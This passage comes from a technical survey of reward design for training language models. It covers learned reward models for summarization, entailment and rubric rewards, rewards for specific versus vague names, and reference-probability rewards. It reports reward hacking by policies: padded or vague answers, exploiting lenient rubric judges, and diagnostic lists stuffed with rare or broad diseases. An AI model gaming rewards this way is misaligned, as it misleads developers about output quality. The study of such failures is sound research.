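The test used only 20 articles and three raters. The reward affected only which sentences the system selected, because a separate model rewrote them afterward. Böhm and colleagues also stopped the system from adding sentences once a summary was 1.2 times as long as its reference, so they couldn't have seen whether their reward encouraged very long summaries.

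### Pushing a learned reward too far

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, tried the same idea at OpenAI on a much larger scale. They collected about 65,000 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts, trained a reward model on them, and used it to train policies with PPO. The full reward for a summary $y$ of a post $x$ was

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

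where $r$ is the reward model's score, $\pi$ is the policy and $\pi_0$ is the model before reinforcement learning. The second term is the usual penalty for drifting from that earlier model. A smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further in pursuit of a high score.

People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained with a moderate penalty to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times as large, trained only to imitate the posters' summaries, was preferred 43% of the time. Part of the advantage came from length, since the policies had learned to write longer summaries. Adjusting for length lowered the preference for the policies by about 5 percentage points.

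Stiennon and colleagues then varied the penalty with an earlier version of the reward model. As they loosened it, people first liked the summaries more and then less, while the reward model predicted that people would like them more and more. The worst summaries were long and full of odd phrases, though they still conveyed the gist of the post.

A similar test on ROUGE involved no training. A model wrote up to 2,048 summaries of each post, and a program kept the one with the highest ROUGE score. Choosing from more summaries optimizes the score more strongly. Quality peaked earlier under ROUGE than under the learned rewards, and at a much lower level.

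ROUGE also became less informative as the policy improved. It matched people's preferences in about 57% of comparisons between summaries from a model trained by imitation, but in only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from the policy trained on human preferences. The larger reward model matched people's preferences in 62% of this second set of comparisons. These were hard to judge, and people agreed with one another on only about 60% of them.

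The reward models had weaknesses that a policy could exploit. When people edited a summary to improve it and the edit made it shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The reward models also sometimes gave a higher score to a summary that ended with "What should I do?", even for posts from a forum where people tell embarrassing stories and don't ask for advice. The smaller model made this mistake in about two thirds of cases and the larger one in about a quarter.

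### Rewarding agreement with the source

The reference summaries can be poor too. Stiennon and colleagues found that people rated the first three sentences of a news article higher than its reference summary, 6.23 against 5.54 out of 7. Much of the gap arises because the three sentences are longer. But when the researchers examined 20 articles with especially large gaps, 10 of the reference summaries contained information that wasn't in the article. Rewarding a policy for matching such references can teach it to make things up.

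Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, replaced the reference with the article itself. They used an *entailment* model, which estimates whether one text follows from another. The reward takes three steps:

1. The policy writes a one-sentence summary of a BBC news article.
2. The entailment model reads the article and the summary, and estimates the probability that the article supports the summary.
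3. The reward is the logarithm of that probability, combined with a penalty for drifting from the original summarizer. A constant, $\alpha$, sets the weight of the penalty.

For 100 articles, three people answered yes-or-no questions about each summary. The table shows the percentage of "yes" answers and the average summary length in tokens over the full test set.

| Summaries | Supported by the article | Salient | Concise | Length |
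|---|---|---|---|---|
| References | 23.6% | 62.6% | 30.3% | not reported |
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.3% | 61.6% | 35.0% | 21.7 |
| Stronger penalty ($\alpha = 0.2$) | 39.0% | 70.6% | 45.3% | 20.1 |
| Weaker penalty ($\alpha = 0.1$) | 56.6% | 78.0% | 61.0% | 17.7 |

The references did so badly because some of their facts were missing from the articles. Each reference was originally its article's opening sentence, which the dataset's creators removed from the text. ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 before reinforcement learning to 41.8 for the model trained with the weaker penalty, even though people rated that model best.

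When Roit and colleagues used the same entailment model to remove unsupported summaries from the training data, and then trained in the ordinary way, people judged only 31.3% of the resulting summaries supported. A good entailment model alone therefore doesn't explain the gain.

But a summary can earn this reward without being useful, for example by copying a sentence from the article or by being too vague to be wrong. The policy became less specific but copied only slightly more than before. The share of its words that also appeared in the article rose from 69% to 75%, and the copied stretches stayed short. To study the loss of detail, Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose changes during training altered the entailment model's classification, usually from unsupported to supported. In 27, the policy had dropped a detail, such as the reason for an arrest. In 13, it had replaced a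 detail with something broader, such as saying that two astronauts "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida".

The entailment score doesn't reward the missing detail. Only the penalty for drifting from the original model discourages the policy from shortening its summaries further, and it wasn't always enough. With the stronger penalty, a policy with 11 billion parameters changed its average length only slightly, but one with 220 million began writing summaries half as long as the references. Roit and colleagues suggest that the penalty works better with a larger original model because that model assigns lower probabilities to uninformative summaries.

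The entailment model was also far less strict than people. It accepted 94.7% of the summaries from the policy with the weaker penalty, while human raters, who were told to reject even slight deviations, accepted 56.6%. Most of the unsupported summaries contained small additions, such as names, numbers or job titles. One called a man in the article the Irish ambassador. He had held that post, but the article didn't mention it. The entailment model accepted most of these additions, perhaps because it had learned some of the facts in its training.

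### From summaries to long answers

A more recent comparison tests ROUGE on current models, though with long answers instead of summaries. *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* trained Qwen2.5-3B with GRPO on requests such as explaining a scientific idea in simple terms. The reference answers averaged 185 words.

The researchers compared four rewards. The first two were ROUGE-L and BERTScore, which matches words by their embeddings. The third was PrefBERT, a model with 150 million parameters that reads an answer and a reference and predicts a rating. It learned from about 19,000 answers that the paper describes as rated by humans. The fourth was a general reward model with 3 billion parameters that learned from pairs of better and worse answers and doesn't use a reference. GPT-4 then rated the trained models' answers from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers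 also rated answers to a sample of 150 prompts without knowing which model had written each answer.

| Reward | GPT-4's rating | Human rating | Average words | Answers with structured formatting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 3.59 | 3.21 | 194 | 29% |
| ROUGE-L | 3.37 | 3.31 | 182 | 22% |
| BERTScore | 3.49 | 3.23 | 180 | 24% |
| PrefBERT | 3.98 | 3.36 | 258 | 81% |
| Larger reward model | 3.99 | 2.55 | 710 | 67% |

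GPT-4 rated the model slightly lower after training on ROUGE-L or BERTScore, but human raters scored it slightly higher, so it isn't certain that the training did harm. Neither reward gave the policy much to learn from. ROUGE-L rose by only 0.05 during training. The GPT-4 rating of a smaller policy, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell further, from 3.21 to 2.62 with ROUGE-L and to 2.47 with BERTScore.

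The larger reward model shows the length bias most clearly. Its scores rose with the number of words, and by step 60 the policy trained with it was writing answers as long as the software allowed. GPT-4 rated these answers as highly as those from the policy trained with PrefBERT, but people rated them far below the answers the model wrote before training.

PrefBERT was the best of the four rewards by human rating, but its lead is uncertain. Its overall rating is given as 3.36, which is lower than its ratings for each of the three kinds of request (3.5, 3.55 and 3.6), so at least one of these figures must be wrong. Training with PrefBERT also led the policy to format most of its answers with headings or lists. The raters found such answers easier to read, but Su's experiments suggest that formatting alone can raise the ratings a language model gives, so some of the gain in GPT-4's ratings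 may have come from the formatting.

### Rubric rewards

Instead of one overall score, a developer can give the judge a rubric. The judge marks each criterion as met or not met, and a program adds up the weights:

$$R = \frac{\sum_k w_k\, g_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $g_k$ is 1 if the judge marks that criterion as met and 0 otherwise. Some rubrics also list faults with negative weights, and an answer earns credit for avoiding them.

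Suppose a rubric for a question about a sprained ankle gives 3 points each for recommending rest, listing the signs of a fracture and saying when to see a doctor, and 1 point for making no false statements. A long answer that covers all three topics but invents a treatment earns 9 out of 10. A short, accurate answer that leaves out when to see a doctor earns 7.

This reward can go wrong in two ways. The judge may misread a criterion and give credit for something the answer doesn't contain, a problem that a better judge can reduce. The rubric may also omit something important or give it too little weight, and then even a judge that applies it perfectly can give the wrong reward.

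Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the two problems separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. One set of runs used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and another used gpt-oss-120b, which is stronger and costs more to run. A panel of three leading models not used in training, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the results.

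### When the judge misreads the rubric

To find misreadings, Mahmoud and colleagues gave the panel the same answers and rubrics. Every 25 training steps, they looked at the criteria the training judge had just begun to credit. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it.

| Training judge | Medical: wrong new credits | Science: wrong new credits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
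| gpt-oss-120b | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

With the weaker judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. Larger policies had the same problem. In medical runs using policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the share of wrong credits rose about as much.

The two judges had looked more similar before training. Mahmoud and colleagues measured how closely they agreed with medical experts on a separate set of answers, with 100 meaning perfect agreement. GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3, gpt-oss-120b scored 80.2, and the panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. As in Liu and colleagues' experiments, agreement on fixed answers poorly predicted how well a judge would work in training.

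Both judges misread criteria in the same ways, although GPT-4o-mini did so about seven times as often. In 36% of cases, the answer met only part of a criterion, for instance by explaining two items when the rubric required three. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied or left unexplained. In the other 29%, it accepted a related but different claim, or an answer that was merely on the right topic. With training, the policy produced more of each kind, in roughly the same proportions.

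Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a warning sign that needs no second judge. They put the rubric into the policy's prompt, let the policy write answers $y$, and then compare how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

$$\Delta = \text{mean}\left[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x, \text{rubric})\right]$$

The log-probabilities are averages per token. $\Delta$ is normally negative and approaches zero as the policy learns to write the same answers without seeing the rubric as it would write with the rubric. In every run, $\Delta$ peaked within 100 steps of when the panel's scores peaked. With the weaker judge, both peaked around the middle of training, while the training reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore use $\Delta$ to decide when to stop training. But $\Delta$ measures progress toward answers that follow the rubric, so a developer can't use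 it to detect that the rubric is incomplete.

### When the rubric leaves something out

To look for omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel of three models compare the medical policy's answers from before and after training with the stronger judge, once with the rubric and once without it. The panel preferred the trained policy's answers on 85.8% of prompts when it had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% when it didn't.

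The panel's ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7, show what had changed:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had grown from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. They covered more of the rubric criteria but also contained more false claims. This is the same padding problem, except that the padding was whole paragraphs instead of synonyms or guesses.

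The likely cause is how people and models write rubrics. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing every way it could be misleading or bloated. About 90% of the weight in these rubrics went to content that should be present, and less than 9% to avoiding errors and other faults. During training, the share of content criteria that the policy satisfied rose from 28% to 43%, while the share for avoiding faults slipped from 52% to 50%. Longer answers satisfied more of the content criteria, but not more of those for avoiding faults. These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train on rubrics with a different balance to see whether the answers would improve.

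A stronger judge still reduced the harm. In medicine, the overall rating fell by 2.26 points with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and by 0.95 with gpt-oss-120b. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31.

An outside test may not reveal that a rubric is incomplete. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, the policy trained with the weaker judge improved until step 200 and then declined. The policy trained with the stronger judge rose from 0.21 to about 0.32 and stayed there, but the panel's overall rating of its HealthBench answers, made without the rubrics, fell from 4.64 to 4.41. HealthBench also gives most of its weight to content that should be present, so it misses some of the same problems as the training rubrics.

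The judges without a rubric weren't neutral either, because they were told to rate conciseness as one of five qualities and to score a long answer with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. Different instructions might have reduced their preference for the untrained model. Each training set-up was also run only once, and no human experts compared the two models' answers.

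## How should a name be rewarded when it is right but too general?

A name can be partly right, but it is too short for a rubric, which gives separate credit for each thing that a long answer gets right. A reward for matching meaning gives "warbler" nothing when the reference is "golden-winged warbler", so a policy that isn't sure of the species loses nothing by guessing. Rewarding any true name instead gives the policy no reason to name the species.

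### A fixed set of classes

Most of this difficulty goes away if the task specifies how detailed the answer should be. In *Visual-RFT*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2-VL-2B, to classify flowers, pets, aircraft and cars. For plants, the prompt asked for the species. The model was rewarded for an exact match and for following the format. With one training photograph per class, about 100 in total, reinforcement learning raised average accuracy from 56.0% to 80.3%, while ordinary training on the same photographs lowered it to 51.7%. *Visual-RFT++* (2026), a follow-up, also found that reinforcement learning did much better when there were only a few photographs per class.

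A model can't learn much about what a car looks like from one photograph, so some of the gain may come from learning how detailed each collection's labels are and how they are worded.

A developer can also let the model answer freely and then convert the answer to the class with the nearest embedding. In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026), this worked better for half of the models than giving them the list of classes. It would be risky as a reward, though, because "warbler" would become whichever species' name has the nearest embedding, and a vague answer could earn full credit by luck.

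### Measures that disagree

Without a class list, even measuring success is hard. Conti, Mancini and colleagues (2025), in *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers*, asked 13 models what type of object was in each photograph and scored the answers in four ways:

- *Text inclusion* is the share of answers that contain the reference name.
- *Llama inclusion* is the share that a small judge, Llama 3.2 3B, accepts.
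- *Semantic similarity* is the embedding similarity of the whole answer to the reference.
- *Concept similarity* splits the answer into phrases and uses the one closest to the reference.

On cars and aircraft, where the labels are most detailed, these measures rank systems very differently:

| System | Text inclusion | Llama inclusion | Concept similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV 7B | 0.0 | 76.7 | 32.4 |
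| Idefics2 8B | 0.0 | 67.0 | 33.6 |
| Qwen2-VL 2B | 12.9 | 60.7 | 62.3 |
| InternVL2 8B | 2.3 | 32.5 | 49.4 |
| CLIP retrieval | 7.0 | 18.1 | 56.1 |

LLaVA-OV 7B, whose answers were probably true but vague, got the highest score from the judge and the lowest concept similarity of all the models. The judge apparently favors generic names. For a photograph of a caprese salad, it accepted "food" and rejected "creamy sauce", although "creamy sauce" had the higher concept similarity. But it wasn't consistent, and rejected "handheld device" for a cellphone. It may also have accepted clearly wrong answers, because Llama 3.2 3B did little better than chance on VerifyBench's text answers.

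A policy trained on this judge's verdicts could earn high reward by answering "car" every time, while one trained on concept similarity could earn it by giving a specific but wrong name.

Naming the subject in the question makes some answers more specific. Conti and colleagues replaced a general question about the object in an image with questions such as "What type of flower is in this image?", and an average of 12.5% of generic answers became specific. Adding "Be specific" to the general question mostly produced more wrong answers.

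### Scoring against a taxonomy

If the labels belong to a taxonomy, a program can calculate how far an answer is from the reference. Snæbjarnarson, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy-Aware Evaluation of Vision-Language Models*, list every category from the top of the tree down to the answer, do the same for the reference, and count the categories that the two lists share. Dividing by the length of the answer's list gives precision, and dividing by the length of the reference's list gives recall. With a simple tree that runs from animal to bird to warbler to golden-winged warbler, the scores are:

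| Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| golden-winged warbler | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| warbler | 1 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| bird | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| blue-winged warbler | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |

These scores describe a model's errors well, but they would make questionable rewards. Precision gives full marks to "animal". Recall gives the wrong warbler species the same score as "warbler", so guessing a species never scores lower than answering "warbler". F1 ranks the wrong warbler species above the correct answer "bird", and it favors guessing a species over answering "warbler" once the policy has a 43% chance of being right.

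The program also has to find the answer's place in the tree, and text similarity is an unreliable way to do this. Snæbjarnarson and colleagues compared several similarity measures with the taxonomy scores on 100,000 pairs of labels. For species names, the rank correlation between sentence-embedding similarity and precision was only 0.02. The correlation with recall was 0.25 in a test where every label was true but some were broader than others. Word overlap had a higher correlation with recall, 0.41, probably because a broader name can share a word with a narrower one, as "seal" does with "gray seal".

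Rewarding each level separately has worked in training. *TaxonRL* (2026) rewarded correct predictions at several taxonomic levels as well as the final answer. It reached 91.7% accuracy on a fine-grained visual task, 1.9 points more than GRPO with a reward for the final answer alone. *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification* (2025) also rewards each level of a patent's label. It gives more credit for the finer levels because they are harder to get right, with more than 500 subclasses compared to 8 top-level sections.

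### A standard that depends on the other rollouts

Angheben and colleagues wanted a reward that needs no taxonomy. In their method, SpeciaRL, a judge sorts each answer into one of the six categories introduced earlier. They rank these from worst to best as wrong, abstain, generic, less specific, specific and more specific.

They first checked whether the model gave vague answers because it didn't know the specific names. Qwen2.5-VL-7B gave the specific name or a narrower one for 39.5% of photographs of flowers, food and pets. When it answered each question 64 times and the judge picked the best answer, the share rose to 74.2%. Some of those extra names were surely lucky guesses, but the model could evidently be more specific than it usually was. For other photographs, even the best of 64 answers was generic, and demanding a specific name there would encourage wrong guesses.

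SpeciaRL therefore sets the standard separately for each photograph. The best category among the rollouts becomes the minimum, and every rollout that reaches it earns 1. The rest earn 0. If the best answer is narrower than the reference, the minimum stays at "specific", and wrong answers never earn anything. Here is the rule applied to five groups of rollouts for the golden-winged warbler:

| Rollouts | Minimum | Rewards |
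|---|---|---|
| golden-winged warbler; Vermivora chrysoptera; warbler; blue-winged warbler | specific | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| warbler; warbler; bird; blue-winged warbler | less specific | 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| bird; bird; bird; blue-winged warbler | generic | 1, 1, 1, 0 |
| I don't know; robin; sparrow; blue-winged warbler | abstain | 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| robin; robin; sparrow; blue-winged warbler | none reached | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

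Rewarding only specific names would treat the first group the same way but give 0 to every answer in the other four, so GRPO would learn nothing from them. Under the adaptive rule, the policy learns from the second, third and fourth groups that a correct general name, or even no answer, is better than a wrong species. In the third group, the wrong guess has an advantage of −1.73 and each "bird" has +0.58.

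A drawback of this rule is that the same answer can earn 1 in one group and 0 in another, so a cautious answer is protected only while most of the other rollouts are cautious too. Suppose the policy is right 20% of the time when it tries to name the species, so a guess earns 0.2 on average. "Warbler" earns 1 only if no other rollout names the species correctly. If three others guess, this happens 51% of the time, and "warbler" is the better choice. If nine others guess, it happens only 13% of the time, and guessing is better.

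### Correctness against specificity

Angheben and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 3,000 bird photographs, with ten rollouts per photograph, then tested it on other subjects. They used Qwen3-30B as the judge in training and Llama3-72B as the judge in testing.

*Correctness* is the share of answers that the judge doesn't label wrong. *Specificity* is the average score of those answers, where a specific or narrower name scores 1, a less specific one 0.75, a generic one 0.5 and an abstention 0.25. The harmonic mean combines the two. A model that always abstained would have a correctness of 1 and a specificity of 0.25, giving a harmonic mean of 0.4.

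| Model | Flowers, food and pets: correctness | Specificity | Cars and aircraft: correctness | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.846 | 0.742 | 0.919 | 0.555 |
| Prompt with "be specific" | 0.832 | 0.816 | 0.890 | 0.652 |
| Ordinary training | 0.807 | 0.935 | 0.857 | 0.789 |
| Reward for specific or narrower names only | 0.785 | 0.875 | 0.833 | 0.825 |
| Adaptive reward | 0.848 | 0.920 | 0.855 | 0.818 |

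On flowers, food and pets, the adaptive reward made the model much more specific without making it wrong more often, while the fixed reward lowered correctness by 6 points. On cars and aircraft, both rewards increased the number of wrong names, and the increase was only slightly smaller with the adaptive reward.

Much of the adaptive reward's lead comes from the pet photographs, where its harmonic mean was 0.879 and the fixed reward's was 0.749. On flowers, the two scored 0.934 and 0.923. The model trained with the fixed reward gave generic names for 39% of the pets, more than before training, although that reward gave no credit for generic names. This result is strange enough to suggest an unlucky training run. The adaptive reward also improved correctness with two variants of GRPO, but by 2 and 3 points instead of 6.

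On new bird photographs, the fixed reward did slightly better, with a harmonic mean of 0.968 against 0.965. Both models named the exact species about 93% of the time. Once a policy is this accurate, nearly every group contains a specific answer, so the two rules reward the same answers.

On Conti and colleagues' measures, the same training raised text inclusion on cars and aircraft from 16.4 to 24.9 but lowered Llama inclusion from 70.4 to 63.8. Correctness fell by about as much as Llama inclusion, from 0.919 to 0.855, so the drop in Llama inclusion may simply reflect the additional wrong answers rather than give more evidence that the small judge favors vague names. The judge accepts "car" as readily as the exact car model, so its score couldn't reflect the gain in detail.

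The measure of correctness may also be too generous, because it counts answers narrower than the reference as correct even though the judge never sees the photograph. On flowers, the share of these answers rose from 0.1% to 13.6%. Training on birds had rewarded scientific names, and the model began to use them elsewhere, even answering "Felis catus" for a cat. If the reference gives only a broader common name for a flower, a Latin species name would count as "more specific" even if the species was wrong.

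Random mistakes by the judge did little harm. In a smaller experiment with 1,000 photographs, Angheben and colleagues moved 10% of the judge's verdicts up or down at random, and the harmonic mean fell from 0.883 to 0.877. When they moved 25%, it was 0.874.

### Fixed partial credit

A simpler alternative is to pay a set amount for each category. Angheben and colleagues tried this too, on flowers, food and pets:

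| Reward | Correctness | Specificity | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for specific or narrower | 0.785 | 0.875 | 0.825 |
| Also 0.75 for less specific | 0.836 | 0.919 | 0.875 |
| Also 0.5 for generic | 0.874 | 0.884 | 0.878 |
| Also 0.25 for abstaining | 0.835 | 0.911 | 0.871 |
| Adaptive reward | 0.848 | 0.920 | 0.883 |

Giving any credit for true but broader names recovered most of the lost correctness. The adaptive reward beat the best fixed version by only 0.005, which is probably within the variation between runs. Correctness dropped by 4 points with an added reward of 0.25 for abstaining, which should have changed almost nothing because the trained model never abstained in the tests.

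Fixed credit also sets how confident the policy must be before it should name a species. If "warbler" earns 0.75 and a wrong species earns 0, naming the species has the higher expected reward only when the policy has more than a 75% chance of being right. A developer who considers wrong names especially harmful can raise the credit for "warbler". The version with credit for generic names had the highest correctness, 0.874, and would be the better choice for such a developer despite its lower harmonic mean.

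The number of rollouts mattered more than the choice between these two kinds of reward. The harmonic mean was 0.883 with 5 or 10 rollouts per photograph and 0.824 with 15. A larger group is more likely to contain a lucky guess, which raises the standard for the other rollouts. This could explain why wrong answers rose from 15.2% to 19.0%, but not why generic answers doubled, from 10.7% to 22.2%. Angheben and colleagues cite another study in which smaller groups also worked better.

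### Diagnoses and other labels

Medical diagnoses can also be right but too general. "Tumor", for example, is correct for many patients but rarely useful. One approach is to have the policy write standard codes. *Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (2026) does this and calculates F1 over the set of codes, so wording doesn't affect the score.

In *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026) kept the diagnoses in free text and trained Qwen2.5-7B on 959 pathology cases. For each case, the policy listed possible diagnoses, and a larger model judged whether any of them matched the correct one. The policy learned to exploit this by adding rare diseases to every list and by using broad disease categories, which the judge tended to accept because they fit many diseases.

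Their remedy for broad categories uses the related diseases that the doctors in the original case had considered and ruled out. If the policy's diagnosis also matches most of these, it is too vague, so the policy gets no credit for the match and loses 0.3. With birds, "warbler" would match the blue-winged warbler, the yellow warbler and any other warbler on such a list, while "golden-winged warbler" would match none of them. This method needs no taxonomy, but someone has to supply the wrong alternatives, and only 384 of the 959 cases came with them.

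To discourage long lists, Hua and colleagues made the reward depend on the position $i$ of the correct diagnosis in a list of $n$:

$$R = \frac{e^{-i/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$ controls how steeply the reward falls with position. It was set to 0.8 when the policy had only the initial information and 1.5 once it had further test results.

| Correct diagnosis | $\tau = 0.8$ | $\tau = 1.5$ |
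|---|---|---|
| The only one listed | 1 | 1 |
| First of three | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Second of three | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| Third of three | 0.06 | 0.15 |

When any list containing the right diagnosis earned a reward of 1, the initial lists averaged 9.6 diseases, and 62.4% of the lists included the right one. The new formula shortened the lists to 7.4 diseases on average and raised that share to 64.8%. After further tests, the policy ranked the correct diagnosis first in 38.2% of cases, up from 31.4%. This comparison varied only the formula, so it doesn't show how much the penalty for vague diagnoses contributed.

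*TrustMed-RL* (Zhan, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) gives partial credit for rare-disease diagnoses. It maps the answer and the reference to standard entries in disease databases, which lets it match many synonyms, and combines this with a language-model judge. When estimating each case's difficulty, it also uses the databases to set a minimum score for related diseases, which the judges can raise but not lower. Such a minimum protects a correct synonym from a strict judge, but it can't stop a lenient judge from scoring a vague answer too highly. The 8-billion-parameter model diagnosed 37.1% of 2,500 cases correctly, 12.4 points more than after ordinary training. The reward also depended on how many specialist reports the policy had obtained, so partial credit may account for little of that gain.

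Topic names for groups of documents can also be too broad or too narrow. *TopicMerge* (2026) handles this without training. It gives a language model a varied sample of documents from each group (e.g. 32) and example labels that show how broad a topic should be.

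## Can a reward avoid comparing wordings?

Two kinds of reward avoid deciding whether the policy's wording matches the reference. The first measures how probable the reference answer becomes after the policy has reasoned about the question. This removes the checker, but the reward still depends on the reference's exact wording. The second measures how well a reader can use the policy's text, for example to answer questions about a photograph. Any clear wording can earn full reward, but the policy may learn to write for that particular reader.

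### The probability of the reference answer

A method called VeriFree, from Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, calculates its reward in three steps:

1. *Reason.* The policy writes its reasoning but no final answer.
2. *Insert the reference.* A program adds the reference answer after the reasoning.
3. *Read off the probability.* The policy processes the combined text once, which gives the probability $p_j$ that it assigns to each token of the reference. The reward is the product of these probabilities.

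If $x$ is the question, $z$ the reasoning, $y^*$ the reference and $\pi$ the policy, the reward is

$$R = \pi(y^* \mid x, z) = \prod_j p_j$$

When only one string counts as correct, this equals exact match on average. Under exact match, the policy would go on to write some answer $y$ with probability $\pi(y \mid x, z)$, and only $y^*$ would earn 1. The expected reward is therefore

$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x, z)\,\mathbf{1}[y = y^*] = \pi(y^* \mid x, z)$$

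Exact match samples an answer and gives a reward of one if it matches the reference and zero otherwise. For a given chain of reasoning, the average of this reward is the probability that the model writes the reference answer next. VeriFree uses that probability as the reward. Zhou and colleagues prove that the resulting updates are no noisier than those from exact match, and usually less noisy.

The two rewards also share a weakness. Suppose the policy writes two different pieces of reasoning about the golden-winged warbler photograph, and each leads to these answers with the following probabilities:

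| | Reasoning A | Reasoning B |
|---|---|---|
| golden-winged warbler (the reference) | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Vermivora chrysoptera | 0.30 | 0 |
| blue-winged warbler | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Expected reward under exact match | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| VeriFree reward | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Chance of a correct answer | 0.90 | 0.70 |

A leads to a correct answer more often, but VeriFree favors B. Gupta and Joshi describe this as trading the false positives of a model-based checker for the false negatives of exact match.

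The update has a second part, which teaches the policy to write the reference after its own reasoning. VeriFree gives this part more weight when the reference was already probable. Two earlier methods always gave it full weight, which Zhou and colleagues suspect encourages bad reasoning. If the reasoning ends with 7 apples and the reference is 6, full weight still teaches the policy to write 6.

The VeriFree experiments used Qwen3 models of three sizes and about 61,000 questions, all with answers shorter than seven tokens. The same models were also trained with a 1.5-billion-parameter judge for comparison. On MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, the largest model rose from 59.8% to 67.2% with VeriFree and to 65.9% with the judge. For the two smaller models, the methods were within half a point of each other. VeriFree therefore did about as well as a judge without needing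 to run one. But a multiple-choice test can't show whether a policy has learned to prefer one wording in free text.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether more reference wordings would help. They had a trained model answer 12,000 mathematics problems and added the answers that Math-Verify accepted to the references. Training on the larger set improved results only slightly, probably because mathematical answers vary little, as with "8/5" and "1.6", and a policy can learn the format the references use. Math-Verify also limited the additions to forms it could recognize. Extra wordings might help more with names like "Vermivora chrysoptera", which share no words with the reference.

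### Averaging over the tokens

Multiplying probabilities works badly for long references, because a single improbable token brings the product close to zero. Yu, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *RLPR*, use the mean instead:

$$r = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\sum_j p_j$$

In their example, a reference's three tokens have probabilities of 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 after one piece of reasoning, and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 after another. The products are 0.0063 and 0.0315, a fivefold difference, while the means are 0.54 and 0.55. A low first probability may only mean that the policy would have started with a synonym, so the smaller difference between the means makes more sense.

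Before this training, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41.4% on TheoremQA, a test of applying theorems to science problems. Training with the mean raised the score to 55.4%, while training with the likelihood of the whole reference lowered it to 33.5%. VeriFree avoids the worst of this problem by leaving out long references.

Yu and colleagues made two further changes. First, they subtracted the score that the reference gets without any reasoning, and set negative results to zero. The subtracted amount is the same for every rollout on a question, so GRPO's formula would cancel it. Any effect must therefore come from the cutoff at zero, which gives the same reward to all reasoning that makes the reference less probable. Second, they dropped questions on which the rewards barely vary, to keep the training method from magnifying tiny differences, as GRPO does with cosine similarity. The TheoremQA score fell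 by 2.7 points without the first change and by 2.9 without the second.

The reward's ability to separate right answers from wrong ones was tested on 100 questions, half of them mathematical, with eight responses to each graded by people. The measure was ROC-AUC, the chance that a correct response scores higher than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. On the general questions, a rule-based checker reached 0.61 and a trained judge 0.69. Gupta and Joshi put the figure for RLPR's reward at about 0.90.

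For a checker that gives a reward of only 0 or 1, the ROC-AUC equals $(1 + J)/2$, so the rule's $J$ was about 0.22 and the judge's about 0.38. Both are low, so they are easy to beat. The responses also came from a model trained by another group, so this test can't show what a policy would learn to exploit.

The gains in training were smaller than these figures might suggest. The table shows average scores on seven tests.

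| Reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 35.6 | 40.9 |
| Rule-based checker | 38.5 | 52.6 |
| Trained judge | not tested | 52.0 |
| VeriFree | not tested | 49.4 |
| RLPR | 42.3 | 53.6 |

RLPR beat the rule by 3.8 points with Llama but by 1.0 with Qwen. VeriFree did worse than the judge here, although it had matched a judge in its developers' experiments. The two papers used different models and training questions, and Gupta and Joshi warn that the grader used for testing can also change a method's score.

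### Why paraphrases still lose

Averaging reduces the penalty for an unexpected wording but doesn't remove it. Suppose the reference has three tokens, "golden", "-winged" and "warbler", and the policy's reasoning ends by identifying the bird in one of three ways. The probabilities are illustrative.

| Reasoning ends with | "golden" | "-winged" | "warbler" | Mean | Advantage under GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
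| golden-winged warbler | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | +1.41 |
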